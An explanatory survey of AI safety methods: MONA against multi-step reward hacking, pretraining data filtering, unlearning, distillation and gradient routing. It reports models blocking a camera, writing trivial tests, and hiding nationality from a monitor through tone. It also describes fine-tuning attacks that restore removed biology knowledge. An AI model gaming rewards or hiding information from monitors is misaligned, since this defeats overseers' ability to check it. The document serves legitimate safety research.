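Some harmful plans take many steps, each of which looks innocent. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this multi-step reward hacking, and distinguish it from cases where a single bad action earns a high reward. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice bad behaviour, but that doesn't work if the agent's plan is too sophisticated for anyone to recognise as bad.

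Their alternative is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, so it learns to do things now that will pay off later. At each step, a MONA agent maximises only

$$r^I+r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. The overseer has to make this estimate by thinking ahead, without looking at what the action actually led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

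A grid world called Camera Dropbox shows the difference. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but if the agent blocks the camera's view, it can push in two boxes and almost double its score. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, but an ordinary agent learns to do it because it leads to more points later. A MONA agent has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves, and an overseer who wants only one box in the hole sees no use in it.

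*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the data released with the original experiment, that the ordinary agent hacked its reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

#### The language-model experiments

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two two-step tasks. In one, it wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned some reward for valid, correct tests and more for a program that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, such as tests that all had the same answer, so an almost useless program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but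 wrote better programs, although both models received the same feedback. This pattern held across ten training runs.

One limitation is that Gemini was already good at these problems. To leave room for improvement, the experimenters told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it learned.

In the other job, the model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave the nationality out, then decided using only the rewritten version. The experimenters had designed the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application.

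The ordinary model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet its penalties from the monitor were below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide the information in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the experimenters changed her nationality to English, it said the same figures left her with "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its performance.

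The experiment shows that reward for a good outcome can produce hidden communication, but it does not show that the monitor taught the ordinary model to hide what it was doing. The experimenters once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the model still hid them. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training.

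#### What MONA guarantees

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive, when choosing an action, to influence any later state or reward. It does have an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by convincing the overseer that a bad action will turn out well. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacking. In the programming job, a model could write, in a single step, a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

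MONA removes one reason for an agent to learn multi-step hacks, but it can't guarantee that the agent won't carry them out. A step that looks good in the short run may happen to set up a hack, and the agent may then be rewarded for finishing it. A model could also have picked up a goal earlier in training and keep pursuing it without any reward.

The theorem also assumes that approval doesn't depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried estimating an action's usefulness by having a fixed, untrained copy of the model finish the job. In the loan experiment, the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decision, and nationality affected the result again, even though the agent couldn't make plans with its future self. Overseers who use a simulation or a market of forecasters to improve their judgment need to make sure that it doesn't reward the same hack.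 A forecaster might correctly predict, without saying why, that a biased summary will earn a high reward.

Developers can adjust how far ahead a MONA agent optimises by training it to count rewards over several steps instead of one. In the Camera Dropbox environment, longer horizons made hacking more common. But when the overseer's judgment was poor, an agent that looked only one step ahead was less reliable, and the experimenters had to lengthen its horizon to get good performance. Even when the overseer's estimates were very noisy, some horizon still worked well in this environment without hacking.

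Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the same grid world with a trained model. The best version never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, so the lack of hacking is little evidence of safety. Heath blames the poor results on too little training, and the run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The overseer had also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack.

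MONA would reduce performance most where an agent could find something that people can't. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA agent would hardly ever learn such a move, because its overseer wouldn't approve. It could still do better than a person, and so improve on imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer correctly estimates how well a human expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

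Farquhar and colleagues didn't think MONA was worth this drawback for systems like those of early 2025, and recommended better monitoring instead. They designed MONA for later systems whose mistakes people can't reliably detect. But such systems could also do more in a single step, such as one message or one computer command. Developers would have to make the steps short enough that none could do unacceptable harm, and Farquhar and colleagues say that nobody knows how short that would be for a strongly superhuman system.

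## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers could try to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more lethal, out of a system from the start. Limiting how hard a system optimises doesn't change what it knows, and a system that has this knowledge can explain it in a single step.

### A learner that knows almost nothing

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposed building an AI that is superhumanly good at learning but knows almost no facts, like an infant who can learn any language but doesn't yet know a word of one. Developers would then teach it a single subject.

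He assumed that AI systems could already improve other AI systems, and that nobody could see what they knew. Developers would have such a system rewrite itself as compactly as possible, as measured by minimum description length (MDL). The new version would have to pass a wide range of tests, but it would be taught first, so it would need only the ability to learn the material. Vocabulary takes up a lot of room and is easy to teach later, so the compact version would leave it out. It would also leave out plans for acting in the world, because any specific plan contains many facts about the world.

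The developers would then teach each copy one subject, using material they had checked. One copy might learn to design hypersonic aircraft but nothing about politics or any human language. Developers could compress the copy again to remove its ability to learn, and restart it from a saved version before each task so that it didn't keep information from earlier ones. Several specialists could work together on larger jobs, as in Drexler's later model of AI services, but Drexler warned that people could also combine safe specialists into a dangerous system.

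In today's language models, the ability to learn is harder to separate from knowledge. Their training procedure contains no facts, as Drexler noted of machine learning in 2015. But much of a model's skill at learning, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, comes from training on an enormous range of text. Training a model to be a strong learner therefore tends to give it broad knowledge as well.

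Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) suggested leaving out knowledge about people. Much safety research relies on systems that learn what people want by modelling their behaviour or judgments. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they give reasons for caution about this and ask researchers to put more effort into designs that work without such models. An AI that has learned very little about people is far from able to trick someone into launching a nuclear weapon. But it's hard to supervise an AI's thinking without teaching it something about its supervisors, so a strict version of the proposal would give up much human oversight. It would also rule out language models, which learn by predicting what people write.

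Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention the more modest option of removing texts about honey pots and about monitoring models' written reasoning. This might leave a scheming model less able to avoid detection.

Developers could measure how narrow a system is by how fast it learns subjects outside its purpose. One suggested test uses many small datasets on dangerous subjects. At intervals during training, developers would copy the system to an isolated machine, train the copy on one of these datasets, see how quickly its errors fall, and then delete it. An AI meant only for proving theorems would do badly on this test if it soon learned to predict human behaviour. The test only checks whether some other method has kept the system narrow. A system that couldn't apply anything it had learned to new cases would be a lookup table, so the goal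 is the least transfer that still lets the system do its job.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering puts these ideas into practice. Developers run a classifier over their training documents, remove those that would contribute to the unwanted capability, and train the model on the rest as usual. The resulting model should be capable in most subjects but not in the dangerous one.

Some developers of biological models already keep dangerous data out of training. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Filters on the training data of general language models are often less specific. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future.

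#### *Deep Ignorance*

The most detailed public test on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data, and others on data without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

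Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the rest and keep those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

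O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons. They found that a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their multiple-choice scores also fell, though not as far as those of models given the best safety treatment after training. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on 53 subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

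Filtering performed best in tests that tried to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted substantially, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the treatments applied after training, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

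But filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for one who had the abstract of the right paper. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding another defence after training helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

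They also tried adding false documents about dangerous biology, hoping to make the models harder to teach. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead. They suspect that even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to make better guesses.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments by others in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke than models that had seen it. They suggest a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge, while a technical fact comes from a small number of documents. If so, filtering can limit what a misaligned system can do, but developers can't rely on it to fix the system's aims.

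#### Other experiments

Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and report that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to chance. An unofficial summary of the paper gives the accuracies as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, accuracy fell from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, which matches the reported 33%. The unfiltered model already scored low, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect an expert model.

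Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of the rest of biology. They filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. If an article on farming mentions a vaccine, for example, a token filter can blank out the medical phrase and keep the rest. Token filtering removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering did, with less loss of other biology knowledge.

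A model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on token-filtered data, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power, which amounts to a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exams and wrote statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It was still easy to train to refuse medical questions, probably because it only had to distinguish between the kinds of text it had learned from and the kinds it hadn't.

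Filtering was less durable in an experiment on protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of proteins. Leaving viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and about as good at others. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded proteins. Even for the largest model, less than $80 of computing restored its ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins to the level of an unfiltered model.

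These models had never seen the viral proteins, so the knowledge was absent rather than suppressed. But a model that already knows nearly all the related material can learn a missing subject with little additional training. The largest model was trained on about 315 billion tokens and needed at most 1.4 billion more to catch up.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. The true figure may be higher, because they base the estimate on the price of the longest attack, which O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand further steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. The need for such data would hinder an amateur seeking detailed weapons knowledge, but Maiwald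 and colleagues note that most viral protein sequences are public.

### Whether filtering scales

Filtering had more effect on larger models in both 2026 experiments, and Maiwald and colleagues cite a third study that found the same in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. All of these models were smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger.

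Filtering has more effect on larger models in the sense that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size, but filtered models can still improve as they get larger. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins, using the correlation between predictions and laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, this correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. If a dangerous task requires a fixed level of skill, filtering may only delay when models reach it.

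It is also unclear whether larger models are harder to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring a capability in a larger model cost more money and took a larger share of the original training, while Rathi and Radford found that the share fell with size.

### Whether narrow data are enough

Filtering removes some of the available text and keeps nearly all the rest, while Drexler's specialists would start with nothing and learn only what people chose to teach them. Siddiqui and colleagues call the modern form of Drexler's approach "curation". Citing Michaud and colleagues (2025), they describe it as deciding which capabilities a model should have and gathering data that teach only those. They say that in practice developers can't list every capability they might want, so curation may be limited to the most general ones.

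A model might also need broad data to become good at a narrow job. This wasn't a problem in the protein experiment, where leaving out viral proteins barely worsened predictions about other proteins. But that model still trained on proteins from the rest of life.

Rathi and Radford provide another small piece of evidence. To label medical tokens, they trained a model with 65 million parameters on educational web pages, and it did slightly better than a general model with 395 million. When medical papers made up half of a later model's training text, however, the labels hardly improved. These are fairly simple pattern-recognition tasks, so they don't show that a system could learn to design aircraft from engineering texts alone.

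### Missed documents

A filter has to catch nearly everything that teaches the capability, because a model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it still picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

They tested the effect of mistakes by randomly flipping some of the filter's labels, so that it kept some medical tokens and removed some harmless ones. The first extra mistakes reduced the slowdown more than later ones did. If the slowdown were inversely proportional to the error rate, for example, a rise from 10% errors to 20% would halve it, while a rise from 40% to 50% would reduce it by only a fifth. The slowdown therefore shrinks gradually, but a developer with an accurate filter loses the most from each additional mistake.

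A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious from the training data. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn the permitted subjects from what remains, though very aggressive filtering made models worse at everything.

In practice, a filter's mistakes are unlikely to be random. A list of English keywords may miss every document in another language, or a whole field that uses different terms. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering mostly affected the virus families they had removed and had little effect on the others. If a filter misses one family completely, the model will probably know about that family roughly as well as it would without filtering. Protection against that family then fails abruptly, even if the filter caught nearly all the documents it was meant to remove.

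Better models also need better filters, but a developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger one to label its data. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models much more capable than the ones they were training. In their experiments, a token classifier trained on a weaker classifier's labels could outperform it, but a document classifier couldn't.

### Knowledge with good and bad uses

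The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents. In the final stage of training, the classifier would have let through almost half of the documents that the word list caught. Discarding harmless documents did not visibly lower ordinary test scores, but a vaccine laboratory might need some of that material.

A better classifier can avoid removing a harmless document that mentions pathogens, but it can't settle whether to remove one that teaches a technique useful for making both vaccines and weapons. Somebody has to decide whether the model should know that technique. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this decision by using an existing test to define what was dangerous.

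Developers could make two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a full one for people they trust. Rathi and Radford think this wouldn't require training twice, because a developer can teach the filtered version the missing material afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company instead run only the filtered model and let approved users connect it to a database of sensitive papers, since the model can understand information in its prompt. Both schemes work only while the company controls the full model or the database.

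*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) goes further and leaves the knowledge in the model. Its method trains the model to refuse dangerous questions unless they follow a special marker, which the company's server can add but ordinary users can't. Approved users keep the benefits of the knowledge, but it is only suppressed, and anyone who has the weights can add the marker to get access to it.

People can also use filtering for political censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a keyword filter can remove a historical event from a model's training data, and that a filter based on a language model can remove a viewpoint. Someone who alters public datasets can also affect models that other companies train on them. Filtering out pathogen protocols is easier to defend than filtering out political opinions, but the method is much the same.

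### Working out what developers left out

A capable model may reconstruct a missing fact from facts it was allowed to learn. Drexler thought that some knowledge could not be reconstructed this way. For example, nobody can infer a language's vocabulary from unrelated sources, because the words are accidents of history, and the same is true of much of biology. But he also thought it could be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much a system might infer from ordinary information about the world.

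Dangerous knowledge is probably a mixture of facts that can be deduced and facts that can be found only by experiment. A clever reasoner might derive a reaction from general chemistry, but could not work out which of a thousand untested mutations makes a virus spread better unless data from related experiments contained the answer. Filtering should therefore remain most effective for experimental facts.

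The protein models mostly failed to generalise from other virus families to one whose sequences had been left out of training. But when Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on permitted data, laboratory results for non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model on viral mutations and 33% on another set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so it stayed ahead.

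These models don't reason in words, and most of the language models in the filtering experiments were weak by 2026 standards. Stronger reasoners could change the result quickly. Suppose a withheld procedure has eight missing details, and a model has the same independent chance $p$ of working out each one. Its chance of getting the whole procedure right is

$$p^8.$$

This is 0.4% if $p$ is 0.5, 17% if $p$ is 0.8, and 66% if $p$ is 0.95. So steady improvement at single inferences could turn a nearly useless model into a dangerous one within a few generations. Details that only experiments can supply would slow this down, unless the model can learn the results.

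Agents can also look up information that was kept out of their training. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a model that only repeats what it reads, but less reassuring for one that can find 20 scattered papers, notice how they fit together and correct their mistakes, which most people couldn't do.

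Rathi and Radford share the worry that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous subject from search results or a few documents the filter missed. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because the model would have to reason about the subject at length before answering, which would give a classifier much more text to check for danger. The classifier's advantage lasts only while the company runs the model itself.

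## Removing or isolating capabilities in a model's weights

Developers can filter data only before training. If a finished model turns out to have a dangerous capability, training a new model costs far more than changing the existing one. With unlearning, developers try to remove that capability from the existing weights with a little further training.

The developer collects two sets of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as papers on making viruses more lethal, and the retain set covers what it should keep, such as encyclopedia articles. Training then adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model is far from what the developer wants. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, give a simple example:

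$$L=L_{\text{retain}}-L_{\text{forget}}.$$

Each term on the right measures how badly the model predicts the text in its set, so lowering $L$ makes the model better on the retain set and worse on the forget set. The retain term is needed to preserve the model's other abilities. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model was trained only to get worse at dangerous biology, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 82.4% to 28.1%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

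### Unlearning and its reversals

The best-known unlearning method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in an early version in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It works on a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model reads. The loss is

$$L=\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}})-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}})-h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\rVert^2.$$

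Here $h$ is the activations at one layer, $h_0$ is the activations at that layer before unlearning, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards something meaningless, and the second keeps the activations for other text close to $h_0$. After training, the activations for a question about virology turn into noise partway through the model, while a question about cooking is processed as before. The loss does not require the facts about virology to be removed from the weights.

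Li and colleagues also wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions to measure dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. (*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a version with about 3,700.) To avoid publishing a guide to weapons, they asked about knowledge that is closely related to the most dangerous knowledge, leads to it or forms part of it. They argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. They also reported that neither hostile prompts nor a simple program that reads the model's activations could recover what their method had removed.

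Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested these claims much more rigorously. They applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then tried to recover the biology knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights. The table gives scores on the biology questions for four of the methods, with a separate score out of ten for the quality of the model's long answers.

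| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. Before tampering, representation rerouting scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means the model answers dangerous biology questions at chance level, with no damage to its other abilities. Tampering restored nearly all of the model's lost score on the biology questions. The only method they compared that held up well against tampering left the model barely able to write.

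These results matter most for models with public weights, but they are also useful to a company that keeps its weights private. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did, so an evaluator can use it to make a pessimistic estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve.

The reversal can happen without an attacker. Jin and colleagues used RMU on Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, and its biology score fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. After they fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers that excluded the life sciences, the score rose to 78.3%.

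A model can therefore score low while its knowledge is almost intact. Scores can even rank models in the wrong order. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored higher than the best of the models treated after training, but were much harder to teach.

Lee and colleagues tested how much a model's good behaviour reveals about its weights. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle. They found the same pattern in models that were meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

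No test of ordinary answers could have distinguished these two models. To find out whether a capability was removed or only suppressed, testers have to try to restore it and compare the effort with what it takes to teach a model that never had it.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a third model to copy the oracle, this time starting from random weights. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Both copies behaved alike, so the difference in learning speed must have come from the weights they started with.

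This suggests a way to turn suppression into something closer to removal. A developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a fresh model to copy the unlearned model's outputs. This is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The fresh model never receives the old weights, so it can learn only what the old model's behaviour reveals. In Lee and colleagues' tests, distilled models relearned the forgotten skill much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and sometimes almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

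The unlearning has to work well before the model is copied. In the arithmetic test, a model unlearned with one method got 80% of additions and subtractions right and 1.3% of multiplications and divisions. A model unlearned with RMU got 62% and 6.8%. The copy of the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the copy of the other model, but better than the RMU model itself.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. If $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the damaged weights are

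$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 and then gets a small random change. The damaged model learns to copy the undamaged one until it recovers most of its useful skills. More damage makes the forgotten skill harder to relearn but lengthens the repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much compute to produce.

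It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to judge every document. This may be the larger advantage, because a company that has already trained its model can find a few thousand clear examples of dangerous text much more easily than it can find every example.

The results were weaker on a real model. When Lee and colleagues used the method on Gemma 2, which has 2 billion parameters, dangerous knowledge took longer to come back, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU. Some other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it with a longer repair.

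### Giving a subject its own weights

Developers can use distillation to remove unwanted capabilities after a model has learned them. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which part of a model stores what it learns, so that developers can later delete that part.

A model learns by making a prediction, measuring the error, and calculating each weight's gradient, which is how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In gradient routing, the developer multiplies some gradients by zero, depending on the topic of the training text, so that the text doesn't change those weights.

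Suppose a model has an ordinary weight of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 reserved for virology, and it predicts by multiplying its input by their sum. For a virology document with an input of 1 and a correct answer of 1, the model predicts 0.6, which is 0.4 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, both weights have a gradient of −0.4. If each training step subtracts half its gradient from a weight, ordinary training raises both weights by 0.2, while gradient routing raises only the reserved one.

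| | Ordinary weight | Reserved weight | Prediction | Prediction without reserved weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After an ordinary step | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| After a routed step | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The routed model learns more slowly here because training changes only one weight, but further documents would bring its prediction close to 1. If the developer then deletes the reserved weight, the routed model predicts 0.5, as it would have without the virology documents. After the same deletion, the ordinary model predicts 0.7, because the remaining weight holds part of what it learned.

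Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons to some layers and routed what the model learned about forests into them. They then deleted those neurons and trained the model a little more to repair the small amount of damage. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, this method removed the model's knowledge of forests better than filtering the training data did.

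Gradient routing can beat filtering because of an effect called absorption. In another model, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in the activations. The words most closely associated with that position afterwards included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which nobody had routed there. Once part of a model specialises in a subject, other text on the subject tends to use that part and so mostly trains it. What the model learns from a dangerous document that nobody labelled may therefore still end up largely in the weights that the developer will delete.

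#### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, at Anthropic and its fellowship programme (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). The earlier method from Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the outputs of certain layers, which let some dangerous knowledge reach other weights. In the stricter version, a document labelled dangerous updates only the reserved weights. When a document is confidently labelled harmless, the model processes it with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other documents train the whole model as usual.

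Shilov and colleagues tested how well this works when labels are missed by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, so the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% as many. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

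Moderate labeling errors do only a little harm, as should be the case for a method that fails gracefully. The share of text the labels missed that leaked into the other weights also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this trend continues, the method would scale better than filtering, but the leading models are thousands of times larger than these.

A more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. They compared this masked model with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the masked model performed worse on biology than either filtered model. It also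 performed better on medicine and chemistry than the model trained with the stricter filter.

They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it was as good at the subject as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter for biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

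Biology made up 3.7% of the training text, or about 137 million tokens. Relearning the subject therefore took the masked model about two-thirds of that amount of biology text, compared with a tenth for RMU. By this measure, masking comes close to removal, unlike RMU. But part of the masked model's resistance may come from being slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early to match its general ability, its advantage over the weaker filter disappeared in the later stages.

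Masking slows learning, because many weights don't learn from part of the text. The paper gives the extra computing needed to reach the same general performance as 5% in one place and 6% in another. That is expensive in a large training run, but it costs much less than training a second model. Shilov and colleagues expect masked models, like filtered ones, to be vulnerable to an attacker who supplies the missing information in a prompt.

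### Switchable modules

A developer may want to give some users a capability without leaving it in the model that everyone else uses. Serving different models is very expensive if each needs its own training run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) shows how to get several such models from one training run. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject. The four subjects tested were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. During training, a virology text passes through the main model and the virology modules. It always updates those modules, but updates the main model only half the time. After training, the developer can switch each subject's modules on or off. This allows $2^4=16$ combinations, so a vaccine laboratory could have virology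 without cybersecurity, and a bank could have the opposite.

With 800 million parameters, GRAM kept and removed these subjects about as well as five separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. In a simpler test on children's stories, it also worked with 20 subjects instead of four. A rival approach, which trains the main model without the sensitive subjects and then trains a small add-on for each, did equally well at first. But unlike GRAM's modules, the add-ons interfered with one another when several were on at once.

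When half the labels were missing, GRAM limited a model's skill at a subject more than filtering or the add-ons did. Roland and colleagues measure this skill by finding the point in training at which an ordinary model was equally good. With the subject switched off, GRAM was as good as the ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and the add-ons.

The 60% figure may make the removal look weaker than it is, because it measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a small model gets most of that skill from knowing the language in general. In larger models, more of the skill comes from knowing the subject. As Roland and colleagues scaled from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on the switched-off subjects fell further behind, and fine-tuning recovered less of it. However, they trained only one model at each of the two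 largest sizes, and their attacker had only about half a million tokens of text on the subject. They also didn't test whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

If the developer deletes the module before publishing the weights, an attacker has to teach the model the subject again. If the developer keeps the module on its server and controls access with a switch, anyone who gains control of the switch gets the whole capability at once, as they would by stealing a password for a less restricted model.

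#### Adding modules to a finished model

Jin and colleagues adapted the idea for models that already exist. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on.

The method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer. These begin as copies of the experts that the model uses more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. In further training, dangerous text updates only the new experts, and the model processes ordinary text without them. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to target any dangerous knowledge that remains. The table shows scores on the dangerous biology questions at each stage and after fine-tuning the resulting model on ordinary instructions.

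| Model | Original | After deletion | After clean-up | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% |
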